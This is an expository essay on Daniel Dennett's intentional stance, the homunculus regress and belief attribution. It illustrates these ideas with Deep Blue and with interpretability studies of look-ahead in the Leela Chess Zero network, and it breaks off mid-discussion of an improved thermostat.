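# Dennett's intentional stance and the distinction between cranes and skyhooks

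## The problem of explaining minds without assuming one

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who wrote about the mind, evolution and free will, and who taught for five decades at Tufts University in Massachusetts. His main problem was how creatures that think, want and understand can exist in a world whose smallest parts do none of these things. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, he asked how a physical thing, such as a person, an animal or a robot, can draw knowledge of the world from perception and use it to act successfully. He took the mind to be a kind of gadget that natural selection had put together with many makeshift fixes, and he wanted an explanation to show how its parts make it work without assuming that any of them already understands what is going on.

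Two of Dennett's ideas bear most directly on this problem. The *intentional stance*, which he presented in *Intentional Systems* (1971), is the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it desires. The other idea is the distinction between cranes and skyhooks, which he drew in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A *crane* is a process that speeds up the production of design and that itself arose from simpler, mindless processes. A *skyhook* is a supposed source of design that did not arise from such processes. Dennett held that cranes account for all design, including minds.

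### Beliefs about things that do not exist

Philosophers use *intentionality* for the property of being about something. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out that a belief can be about an iceberg, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word "intentional" misleads most newcomers because it usually means "on purpose", which is a different and narrower idea. An intention to visit Paris has intentionality, but so do a memory of Paris, a fear of Paris and the false belief that Paris is in Belgium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the term to the Latin verb *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows one can aim at different targets.

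The German philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, when he claimed that all mental phenomena have it and that nothing else does. Some years later he noticed that it is an odd relation. If one house is larger than another, both houses must exist, but when somebody thinks of something, only the thinker must exist. A person can want a two-ton diamond although nobody has ever found one. People once believed in Poseidon, and many children believe in Santa Claus. Neither exists, yet the two beliefs are plainly different, which raises the question of what makes them different if both are about nothing.

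Dennett and Haugeland reject the natural reply that a belief about something that doesn't exist is about an idea in the believer's head. Anybody, including a sceptic, can agree that the idea of Poseidon exists, so believing in the idea is not the same as believing in the god. And a person who wants a two-ton diamond cannot be wanting the idea of one, because he already has that. The reply also fails when the object does exist, since the belief that London is crowded is about the city and not about anybody's thought of it.

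Another oddity is that a belief about a man depends on how the believer picks him out, and examining the man won't reveal how. If I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler, whatever I think. But I can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is harmless.

Tim Crane argues in *Brentano on intentionality* that Brentano's phrase "intentional inexistence" meant that objects exist *in* the mental act. Many later writers have taken it to mean that the objects may not exist, but Crane argues that the puzzle about absent objects belongs to remarks Brentano published in 1911. Crane also denies that Brentano used intentionality to refute the view that the mind is physical, whereas Dennett and Haugeland attribute roughly that argument to him. Whoever first made it, the argument posed a problem for Dennett. If nothing physical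 can be about anything, then no brain state is a belief. Dennett was sure that brains are physical and that people have beliefs, so he needed to explain how a physical thing comes to be about something.

Dennett had met two approaches to the problem as a student. W. V. O. Quine, who taught him at Harvard, examined the sentences in which people report beliefs. These sentences break the usual rules of logic, since swapping one name for another name of the same thing can turn a true report of what Jones believes into a false one. Quine concluded that a respectable science should do without them. Gilbert Ryle, who supervised Dennett's doctorate at Oxford, had mocked the idea of the mind as a "ghost in the machine" and treated much of our talk about minds as talk about what people do and tend to do. Dennett kept Ryle's habit of starting from observable behaviour. He took the logical test for talk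 of beliefs from Quine but rejected Quine's ban on such talk, because he thought nobody could predict human behaviour without it.

### Everyday prediction

*Folk psychology* is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by beliefs, desires and other mental states. It is so familiar that we hardly notice how well it works. Dennett offered to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians how much seven times five is, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He allowed for a few who would mishear, misspeak or be difficult. This is a good bet, and we can make it without knowing anything about mathematicians' brains. We only have to suppose that they understand the question, know the answer and are willing to give it.

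The method also works on animals. A mouse is placed where it can see a cat waiting at a hole on the left and cheese at a hole on the right. We assume that it sees both, and so has beliefs, or something like beliefs, about where they are. We also assume that it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. We then work out what a sensible creature with those beliefs and desires would do, and predict that the mouse will go right. If it goes left, we consider whether it failed to see the cat or was not hungry before we conclude that it is irrational.

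This readiness to adjust the story made the psychologist B. F. Skinner suspicious. An explanation that fits whatever happens may be empty, like the doctor's claim in Molière's play that a powder puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Dennett thought Skinner was half right. The bet on the mathematicians has content, since one could lose it. But it would be just as safe with Martians, if we could converse with them, so we would learn nothing from it about how people in particular work inside. Folk psychology assumes that its subjects are rational, so it cannot explain their rationality.

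Skinner's remedy was to drop beliefs and desires and look for laws that connect physical stimuli with bodily movements. Much of his evidence came from animals that pressed a bar for food in a closed box. Dennett answered with an imaginary experiment in which a mathematician is strapped into such a box and can move only his head. He sees a card that asks what seven times five is, and he can reach a button for 35 and a button for 34 with his forehead. The experimenter gives him a few shocks through the soles of his feet and tells him to answer. He will press 35 without any training. One can describe this as a stimulus and a movement, but the prediction is safe because we assume that he understands the question and knows the answer, which the box lets him give in only one way.

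Dennett made the same point with a mouse that has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose. If the law connected a stimulus with a set of movements, the mouse would still take four steps and jab at the air after the bar was moved an inch further away, but anyone would expect it to take a fifth step.

A behaviourist can fall back on the claim that the animal has learned to bring about an effect in the world, such as the bar going down, by whatever movements it takes. Dennett's counterexample is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. A man trained to press the button under the longer of two pictures will, when shown the illusion, choose the line that looks longer to him. If he had learned to select the line that *is* longer, the illusion could not mislead him. These arguments count against laws that link stimuli to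 outward behaviour. They don't rule out finding mechanical regularities among the brain's own processes, which is where Dennett wanted psychologists to look.

### The reader in the head

Suppose somebody explains how a mouse detects a cat by saying that the mouse's eye sends a message to its brain. A message has no effect unless something reads it. If the brain contains a reader who understands the message, that reader can already perceive and interpret, which is what the explanation was supposed to account for. A second reader could be added inside the first to explain how the first understands, but the second would need explaining too, and so would a third. Philosophers call the little reader a *homunculus*, Latin for "little man", and the endless series of readers the homunculus regress.

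It also doesn't help to say that the series stops at some central place where the real understanding happens, because this locates the understanding without explaining it. As Principia Cybernetica Web explains, the part of the brain that makes the decisions must itself perceive what goes on outside it, so it is another spectator in the theatre.

Dennett said that any theorist who calls an event in the brain a signal, a message or a command takes out a *loan of intelligence*. The theorist assumes that something can read the signal or obey the command, but does not yet say how. He repays the loan when he finds a mechanism that does the reader's job without needing a reader's understanding. Quine avoided such terms because he feared that nobody could ever find the mechanisms, and Skinner thought the terms worthless anyway. Dennett recommended using them and then looking for the mechanisms. Programmers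 in artificial intelligence work this way when they describe a task in terms of information and decisions, then look for a design that performs it. Physiologists who speak of nerves transmitting information take out the same loan, often without admitting it. Dennett also found a use for Quine's logical test that Quine had not intended, which was to show where a theory still lacks an explanation. Wherever a theory relies on the language of belief and meaning, Dennett wrote, "there a little man is concealed".

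In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett described a method from the artificial intelligence of the time for explaining the intelligence that a theory has assumed. Dennett (2008) quoted the passage in *Competition in the brain* and still thought it basically right. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English first divides the job among several subsystems, which might evaluate, remember or discriminate. The programmer openly treats these as homunculi, but each has a narrower job than the whole system and needs less intelligence to do it. He then divides each of them into smaller homunculi that are less intelligent again. At the bottom are homunculi that need only pick the larger of two numbers when told to, and a machine can replace them. This series ends because each step requires less understanding than the one before, whereas the original regress went on forever because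 every reader needed as much understanding as the last.

In *Reductionism ad absurdum*, Nizami argues that Dennett has not reduced the homunculus, and that neuroscientists who interpret the pulses in a nerve are standing in for a being who would have to interpret them inside the brain. The objection has force against a diagram whose boxes contain only labels such as "evaluator". It is much weaker against the bottom level, since engineers know how to build a circuit that compares two numbers and nobody supposes that the circuit knows what a number is. It is less clear whether the levels in between can be explained, because the passage from *Brainstorms* gives only a plan for getting from English questions to such circuits, and the plan may fail when someone tries to carry it out.

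Dennett came to think that his 1978 picture got the bottom level wrong. It suggested an orderly bureaucracy in which every part gets the power it needs and does what it is told. By 2008 he believed that nerve cells compete with one another for energy, raw materials and influence, much as their single-celled ancestors competed to stay alive. He wrote that he had stopped taking the homunculi apart "at least one step too early". On this view, a nerve cell has something like wants of its own. A theorist who says so has again assumed something mind-like, and must explain those wants by the cell's chemistry and ancestry.

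"Magic" here means an explanation of the mind that relies on an understander it doesn't explain. Such an explanation need not involve a soul. John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, agreed that minds are the work of brains, but Dennett complained that he credited the brain's biochemistry with special causal powers and never specified what they were. In his memorial essay *Daniel Dennett*, Keith Frankish, a philosopher who knew him, recalls that Dennett rejected mysterious mental properties as "lazy explanations". Frankish also recalls that Dennett thought the world was full of "real magic", by which he meant natural effects so finely crafted that they astonish us. Like conjuring tricks, these effects can be explained.

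### Predicting a mind and accounting for its existence

Dennett's intentional stance addresses how we can predict what a thing will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it, while his distinction between cranes and skyhooks addresses how a thing with beliefs and desires could have come to exist. A person can answer one of these questions without being able to answer the other. Children predict what their parents will do before they have heard of evolution, and nobody could work out which hole a particular mouse will run to this afternoon from a complete history of its ancestors.

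Treating the mouse as a sensible creature predicts its behaviour because the mouse is mostly well designed for finding food and staying alive. Dennett saw in 1971 that this design also needed explaining, and he named natural selection as the explanation. His 1995 book takes up the matter from there. Suppose a theorist analyses every homunculus in the mouse's brain into simple mechanisms, then says the mechanisms fit together so well because an intelligence arranged them. The theorist is still assuming a mind, now one that existed before the mouse. Such a mind fits Dennett's definition of a skyhook, quoted in Public Discourse, as a "mind first" force, power or process. An explanation that starts from such a mind leaves that mind's own intelligence unexplained.

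## A chess computer and three ways to predict it

In his 1971 paper, Dennett explained the intentional stance using the example of someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) contains a puzzle that can serve as an example. Suppose the computer is playing White. It can win only by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture the knight with a pawn, and then White's rook moves to h4 and gives checkmate. A careless opponent won't expect the computer to give away a knight, but a more careful one could predict the move in three ways.

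### Predicting the knight move

From the *physical stance*, the predictor works from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. He traces the electrical effects of the last keystroke through every circuit until the machine prints its move. He doesn't need to know anything about chess, or even what the printed marks mean. Dennett thought this would work in principle but called it "a pointless and herculean labor", since a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to follow. The method fails only if the predictor is wrong about the state of the machine or about the laws. Because it doesn't depend on anything working properly, it is the only one of the three that can predict a breakdown. In practice, people use it when a single obvious fault is enough to make the prediction, such as when a computer is unplugged and so won't respond.

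A predictor who takes the *design stance* needs the program. He follows its instructions by hand until they produce the knight move, and he assumes that the machine will do the same. What the circuits are made of doesn't matter, as long as each part does its job. He can divide the machine coarsely, into parts that propose strategies and parts that test their consequences, or more finely, into multipliers and dividers, or into transistors and switches. We often take this stance towards simpler things. Somebody who expects a typewriter's bell to ring near the margin is relying on what the bell is for, and has probably never looked inside.

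The design stance is impractical for predicting a strong chess program. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the best programs had already become too complex for their own designers to predict in this way, and the difficulty has since grown. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue processed over 100 million moves per second in 1996. A person checking one move every second, without sleeping, would need more than three years to repeat one second of its work. Even someone with unlimited time can predict the wrong move if the machine breaks down, since a burnt-out component may cause it to print a different move when the program's output should be knight to g6.

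The *intentional stance* keeps the assumption that the program is running properly and adds that it is a good one. The predictor can then ignore the program and look for the best move. Dennett's formula is to ask what the most rational thing for the computer to do would be, given its goals, constraints and information. In the puzzle, the main goal is checkmate, with lesser goals such as winning pieces and defending the king. The rules and the position are the constraints, and the information is where the pieces stand. Knight to g6 is the only winning move, so the computer should play it. A decent player can work this out in a few minutes without knowing anything about electronics or programming.

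The computer's information may be partly wrong, and it may include facts about the opponent. Dennett imagined a computer with information about his inability to see four moves ahead and his weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Such a computer might reasonably choose a move that would be unwise against a stronger player, so a predictor who overlooked that information would expect the wrong move.

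Predictions from the intentional stance also fail when the computer breaks down, and they can fail when it is poorly designed. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that the computer must never give up a knight for a pawn. The computer will then miss the winning move while working as designed. Someone who asks what a rational player would do will fail to predict this, although they could have predicted it by reading the program. The intentional stance also gives no clear answer when several moves are equally good, or when the predictor is worse than the computer at finding the best one. Dennett called these predictions "very precarious", and he credited the programmers for their coming true often enough to be useful.

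Garry Kasparov, then world champion, seems to have met such a failure when he played Deep Blue in 1997. Near the end of the first game, the computer was losing. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, told UALR Public Radio (2014) that it was calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but switched at the last second to a completely different one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports one of the designers' explanation that a glitch kept the computer from selecting any of the moves it had analysed, so it made a random one, which Kasparov took for a deeper strategy. On this account, he looked for a very strong player's reason behind a move that had none. A programmer who knew about the fault could have explained the move at once.

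Kasparov won that game but lost the match. The encyclopedia article *Deep Blue (chess computer)* describes the match as the first that a reigning champion lost to a computer under standard tournament time controls. The writer Nate Silver argues that the strange move shook Kasparov's confidence, though Andy Boyd of the University of Houston thinks nobody will ever fully understand how it affected Kasparov's play.

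### Choosing a stance

One person can take all three stances toward the same computer without contradicting himself. He takes the intentional stance when he plays against it, the design stance when he tries to improve its program, and the physical stance when he repairs it. Dennett therefore called the choice of stance pragmatic, not intrinsically right or wrong. A player who refuses to treat the computer as rational will have to "accept its checkmates", but he has made no error of fact.

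This follows from Dennett's definition of an intentional system as one whose behaviour somebody can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The definition leaves open whether the system really has them. A player who dislikes talk of a computer's beliefs can speak of its information store and goal specifications instead, and still predict the same moves. But Dennett didn't think these terms got rid of the mental notion. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it only in a weak sense. The chess computer has to possess information in a stronger sense, because it uses the information to choose a move.

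The prediction about the mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another has the same form. The mouse's goals are food and safety, its constraints are the two holes, and its information is what it can see. The predictor needs a reason to think the mouse is well designed, and natural selection provides one, as the programmer did for the computer.

He also has to assume some logic. The mouse may believe that there is a cat on the left, and that if there is a cat on the left it had better not go left. We can't predict anything from these beliefs unless the mouse puts them together. Dennett concluded that anyone who ascribes beliefs to a creature must also suppose that it draws at least some of the conclusions that follow from them. We can credit the mouse with either a rule for getting from one belief to another or a further belief that serves the same purpose, without supposing that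 it contemplates the laws of logic. It must have some rules, though, because, as Lewis Carroll had shown, a creature with only beliefs would need another belief about how to apply each of them, and so on without end.

No real creature draws every conclusion that follows from its beliefs. The philosopher Stephen Stich, in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), thought that Dennett had an "unfortunate infatuation with idealized rationality" and that the idea of an intentional system would be better without it. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Comments on Brainstorms* (1981), also saw no need to ascribe perfect rationality, but he thought the point was probably minor.

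Dennett's 1971 paper already contains a reply, which also uses chess. Imagine a large population of poor players who make an average of three illegal moves per game without either side noticing. We would say that they play ordinary chess and sometimes break its rules, not that they play a special kind of chess that permits three illegal moves. Dennett thought belief works the same way. People contradict themselves, but a theory of belief that permitted a set number of contradictions would confuse what people get away with and the standard they are trying to meet.

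This is a good reason not to build errors into the definition of belief, but Dennett admitted that it is less useful for predicting which errors a particular creature will make. As a predictor discovers more lapses, he has to add more exceptions, and the predictions become cumbersome. Eventually he stops assuming rationality and predicts from what he knows about how the thing is built. Dennett noticed this change in how an asylum attendant manages a patient who compulsively resists every suggestion. The attendant works with a known pattern of response, much as a mechanic works with a machine.

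### Repaying the loan

"The computer moved its knight because it wanted to give checkmate" is a good explanation for the computer's opponent, but it doesn't show how a machine could find such a move, because it assumes that the machine is rational. This is why Dennett called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology".

Successful predictions also cannot show how a system works inside. Stich recalls two robots that Dennett invented to make this point, both meant to act like a woman called Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that closely resemble Mary's. The other, Sally, has a program that produces the same actions by a quite different method. If we ascribe Mary's beliefs and desires to both robots, we will predict each one's actions equally well. Similarly, two chess computers with nothing in common inside might both play knight to g6, and an opponent who expected the move would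 not learn from it how the computers differ.

Dennett thought that assuming rationality makes a theory empty only if the theory is meant to explain intelligence. Game theorists and economists also assume that people are rational, and he saw nothing wrong with that, because they are not trying to explain how people come to be rational.

Dennett used the mathematician with the two buttons to argue that Skinner's experiments relied on the same assumption. The assumption was hard to see because the experiments gave the animal almost no chance to be wrong about its situation.

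An experimenter could run the same kind of experiment on the chess computer. If shown the puzzle a hundred times, it will output "knight to g6" every time. This looks like a law that connects a stimulus with a response and has nothing to do with winning. But if the experimenter then moves one black piece so that the rook no longer gives mate on h4, the law can't be used to predict the computer's move. A player can still predict it by asking what would win the game.

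A conventional chess program shows how the method from *Brainstorms* explains the intelligence that the intentional stance assumes. One part of the program lists the legal moves, another plays out the replies to each, and a third scores the resulting positions. The part that lists knight moves needs only the rule for how a knight moves, and the part that chooses between two scores only has to pick the larger number. In an interview with Big Think, Dennett described such parts as agents that might have beliefs and desires, so a theorist can take the intentional stance towards them too.

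Before Deep Blue played a game, its engineers could already explain its apparent intelligence in mechanical terms. According to EBSCO, they put more than two hundred specially made chips into an IBM supercomputer, and thirty-two computers working together let it examine an enormous number of moves. According to *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, it usually searched six to eight moves ahead, and twenty or more in some positions. With enough time, the engineers could trace any of its moves from the final choice down to the comparison of numbers, without having to suppose that a small chess player inside the machine noticed the checkmate.

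### An opponent too strong to predict

In 1971, Dennett advised chess players to predict a computer's move by working out the best move themselves. This often fails against today's strongest engines, because no human can reliably find the best move. Anyone who could always predict the engine's next move could play as well as the engine. But even a beginner who can't predict its moves can safely predict that it will beat him, by assuming that it aims at checkmate and is far better than he is at achieving it.

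We could forecast that the engine will beat a person without attributing goals to it, because it has won nearly all its games against people. A gambler can likewise back a horse that keeps winning without any view about what it wants. But treating the engine as a rational player also lets us predict its moves in a position that nobody has seen before, which we couldn't do from its record of wins alone. For example, we can predict that it won't leave its queen where a pawn can take it for nothing, and that it will force checkmate in two moves if it can.

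### Looking inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an engine that judges positions with a neural network instead of rules written by its builders. They trained the network on games that Leela networks had played against themselves with the help of a search program, and adjusted it to favour the moves that the search had favoured. Unlike the makers of Deep Blue, they did not divide the job among simple parts in advance, so researchers have to find any such parts the network may contain.

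In a normal game, Leela also uses a search program that tries out possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied only the part of the network that takes one position and gives each legal move a probability. This part alone reached a rating of over 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. It has 15 layers of computation and about 109 million adjustable numbers, and each layer keeps a separate set of values for each of the 64 squares. The researchers wanted to know whether it finds moves like knight to g6 by applying rules of thumb to the present position or by working out what will happen next.

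They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly in a way that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the values for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela became less confident of the right move, the replaced values must have carried information it needed.

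In the knight puzzle, the square h4 mattered in the middle layers, even though nothing has happened there yet. It is where the rook will land on White's second move. The landing square of the player's second move also mattered across the whole set of puzzles. When the researchers replaced its values in layer 10, the log odds of the right move (the logarithm of the chance for it divided by the chance against it) fell by 1.88 on average, which is enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the unrelated squares in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

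They also found a component that often carries information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. It contains 4,096 numbers that control how much information passes from one square to another. Setting one of these to zero lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and did more damage than setting the other 4,095 to zero together. Other components connect a square with the squares a particular piece could reach from it. The researchers counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. These come close to the simple parts that Dennett had in mind, because connecting squares by a rook's moves requires no understanding of checkmate.

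Jenner and colleagues also trained a small separate program to predict, from Leela's internal values, where the player's second move would land. It was right 92% of the time, against 15% when they trained it on a copy of the network with random numbers. Nizami's complaint about neuroscientists would apply to this result on its own, because the researchers added the program that reads the values. The experiments in which they replaced values or set them to zero are better evidence, because they show that the network itself uses the information to choose its move.

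The loan is still only partly repaid. Jenner and colleagues do not know the exact procedure that the network follows, and they chose puzzles in which looking ahead would help. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network also uses information about the player's third and fourth moves, though the evidence for the fourth is weak. Cruz then examined puzzles with two first moves that Leela rated about equally good. Disturbing the values on the squares of one line of play often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. Even so, Cruz could not say whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. An opponent would predict the same move either way, but repaying the loan requires an answer to that question.

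Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that the network can work out the right move and then fail to play it. They developed a way to see which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped at a given layer. Its play generally became stronger from layer to layer, rising in their tournament from a rating of 351 at the input to 2268 at the output. But in 8,648 difficult puzzles, some earlier layer had the right move and the final output did not. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that met the same standards of difficulty. Jenner and colleagues' experiments gave similar results on the puzzles Leela got wrong, which suggests that it was still looking ahead in the usual way.

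Of these puzzles, 87.3% required a sacrifice, and Leela usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favoured safe play too strongly. They altered the values in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the altered network solved 519 that the original had missed but failed 129 that the original had solved. A preference for safety probably helps in ordinary games but hurts in positions that can be won only by a sacrifice. The researchers found such failures in several Leela networks, but they tested the cause in only one.

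This is the kind of failure Dennett expected from a flaw in design. Nothing has broken, but the network still does not make the rational move. The network can also estimate the chance of winning from a given position. When Sandmann and colleagues had it judge the positions after the right move and after the move it chose, it gave the right move the better chance in 97.0% of these puzzles. A player trying to save the intentional stance might say that Leela wants safety more than he had supposed, but it is hard to find one set of beliefs and desires that makes sense of both the estimate and the choice. The explanation has to come from how the layers work, and Dennett thought a predictor would turn to a system's workings once it had shown enough lapses.

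Leela finds the winning moves in these puzzles when its search program is switched back on and given enough time. Because the last layer favors safe moves, the search takes longer to find the winning ones, so an opponent who expects the sacrifice is more likely to be right in a slow game than in a fast one.

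## The thermostat, the lectern and what counts as a believer

A chess player can predict a computer's moves by treating it as a rational agent, without asking whether it really believes anything. Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that no further question remains. If this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and abundantly, the system is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word".

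Dennett's position fell between two common views of belief. On the first, asking whether a man believes there is milk in the fridge is like asking whether he has a virus. The answer is a fact about the state of his body, and physiologists who knew enough about brains could find it even if he refused to talk. On the second, the question is more like asking whether he has style or talent, and the answer depends on the interests of the person asking. Dennett agreed with the first view that there is an objective fact about what the man believes, but he thought we can discover it only by treating the man as a rational agent and seeing whether our predictions come true.

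### The rules for attributing beliefs and desires

The basic rule is to attribute the beliefs that a system ought to have, in the sense that a well-designed creature would have them in that situation. The best guide to these beliefs is what the creature has had a chance to perceive. People normally come to know about the things around them, so if a man watched somebody load a gun and later says he didn't know it was loaded, we will want an extraordinary explanation before we believe him.

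However, nobody learns everything that his senses could teach him. A guest at a party could work out the ratio of people wearing spectacles to people wearing trousers, but he won't have a belief about it unless he cares. Dennett therefore narrowed the rule to truths that the system's experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. This still credits people with slightly too many beliefs, because they forget even important things.

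To know what is relevant to a system's interests, we need to know what it wants. The rule is to attribute to it the desires it ought to have. For people, the list starts with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. When a man is asked repeatedly why he is doing something, the questions usually stop once he mentions one of these, since nobody needs a further reason for wanting to avoid pain. We then add desires for whatever the system believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to its other ends.

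We could never work out from these rules that a man wants a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy unless he said so. But Dennett thought speech can also make a desire look more exact than it was. He imagined a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. The customer has no number in mind, but once he names one, he has a reason to want exactly that many. We often face milder demands for precision, and they encourage us to think of beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head. Dennett thought some beliefs are rather like stored sentences but are poor models for the rest.

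The predictor also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, so that it believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself. He then weakens this assumption as the facts require. Only the conclusions that bear on the system's present situation matter, even though the assumption seems to give it infinitely many.

Since these rules produce mostly true beliefs, each false belief needs a special history to explain it. Dennett pointed out that this history itself consists mainly of true beliefs. A man may believe something false because Jones told him so, but he may be right that Jones told him, that Jones is clever and that Jones meant no deception. Another man hallucinates and believes that there is a snake on the next barstool, but he is right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake on it.

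Dennett concluded that believers mainly believe truths. He doubted that anyone could count beliefs, but guessed that his basic rule for attributing them would cover more than nine-tenths. Even if everything the ancient philosopher Democritus taught about physics was false, he had countless true beliefs about matters such as which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals. It is hard to accept that someone holds a belief if nothing in their history explains it. A man in a bar once telephoned a biologist Dennett knew to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they are not. Dennett thought it would take "a bit of a story" to persuade us that the man had really believed rabbits were birds.

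The intentional stance predicts people much better than the rules of astrology, which succeed only by luck or when their predictions are too vague to fail. We overlook this because we notice the cases where the stance works less well. We can't use it to predict the exact words of a politician's next speech, though we may be able to predict that he will side with the unions against his party. Dennett asked his audience to suppose that the American Secretary of State announced that he was a paid Soviet agent. Nothing like it had ever happened, yet anyone could predict that the President would meet the Cabinet and suspend him, that reporters would write about it, and that their readers would send letters to the editor. No physicist or biologist could predict any of this with the methods of his own science.

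### The lectern that wants to stay put

The strategy works on a surprising range of things. We can say that a clam won't open its shell until it concludes that the danger has passed, or advise gardeners in places with late spring storms to plant apple trees that are cautious about deciding that spring has arrived. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground, but that you can trick it into taking the second best. Some of these descriptions are obviously jokes or teaching aids, but Dennett refused to begin by sorting real believers from things we merely treat as believers, because he thought the job would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary ruling. Instead, he asked whether his definition excluded anything at all.

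Dennett's test case was the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. If this successful prediction is enough to make the lectern a believer, then everything else is one too.

Dennett replied that the intentional stance doesn't help us predict what the lectern will do. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose a belief and a desire to fit. That belief and desire also fail to give us a correct second prediction. If two porters carry the lectern into the corridor, it should resist or try to come back. It will do neither, so we would have to invent a new desire to suit its new position. If we lift a mouse away from its cheese, however, it will usually find its way back, by a route we had not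 seen it take. The definition therefore requires that the stance predict a system's behaviour "voluminously" as well as reliably.

This reply has a weakness, because whether the stance gives us new predictions depends on what we could have predicted without it. An engineer who understands a thermostat completely gains nothing by crediting it with beliefs. A cleverer engineer might gain nothing by crediting a space probe with them either. It would be strange if whether the probe had beliefs depended on how clever the engineer was. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes written as if it did, but he rejected that view. He said that we are free to take the stance or not, but how well it works if we do is an objective fact.

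### Martians who can do without beliefs

The philosopher Robert Nozick put this difficulty to Dennett in a stronger form. He imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict, days in advance, the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average on the paper tape. They never need to treat anyone as having beliefs or desires. If we are not believers from their point of view, it seems we are believers only from the point of view of observers with limited minds.

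Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing a real pattern in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. They could still fail to notice that countless other movements, or an order placed by a different person, would have had the same effect on the market. They would then be like someone who has studied one spark plug down to its atoms but doesn't realise that a different kind would also run the engine.

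The Martians could discover some of this by calculating what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his left hand, or sent a letter, and so on. But they could not tell from a list of such results which further cases belonged on it. To say what all the cases have in common, they would need some notion of ordering shares, and so of somebody who wants them.

Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human being who both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. She repeats her husband's news that he will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner, then asks him to buy a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a large metal vehicle with rubber tyres will stop in the drive within an hour, and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he has to calculate an enormous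 number of physical events, including the car slowing down at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, so his success looks like magic to the Martian.

Dennett noticed a flaw in this story. A Martian who makes a bet with a human being is already treating him as someone who has beliefs and wants to win, so it is odd that he can't see Mrs Gardner in the same way. The human could avoid this by disguising himself as a Martian, but Dennett thought the flaw was instructive. He took it to show that no creature that communicates and makes predictions can avoid taking the intentional stance towards itself and its fellows. A member of his audience in Oxford objected that the Martian could also calculate the human's movements, so the winning prediction would not surprise him. Dennett agreed that the Martian would foresee the words, but thought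 the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the car and the junction could produce a true sentence about them.

The Martian's method is more accurate than the human's, since only the Martian would know if the car were going to break down. But whoever is watching, a few facts about a dinner predict what would otherwise take a vast calculation, and this is enough to answer the charge that beliefs exist only for limited minds. Someone could accept all of this and still insist that a true believer must also have the right kind of internal workings.

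### Giving a thermostat more to do

Dennett thought that his definition of a believer already implied a good deal about its internal workings, and he used a thermostat to explain why. An ordinary thermostat has no concept of a boiler or of heat, so it is too generous to credit it with even half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. At most, it can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. The letters are appropriate because an engineer could connect the same device to other equipment to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state concerns the temperature of a room only because somebody has attached it to a heat sensor and a boiler.

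Suppose we improve the thermostat. We give it an eye that can recognise people huddled together and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. We teach it some geography, so that if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. We let it choose the fuel, find the cheapest reliable dealer and check the windows for draughts.

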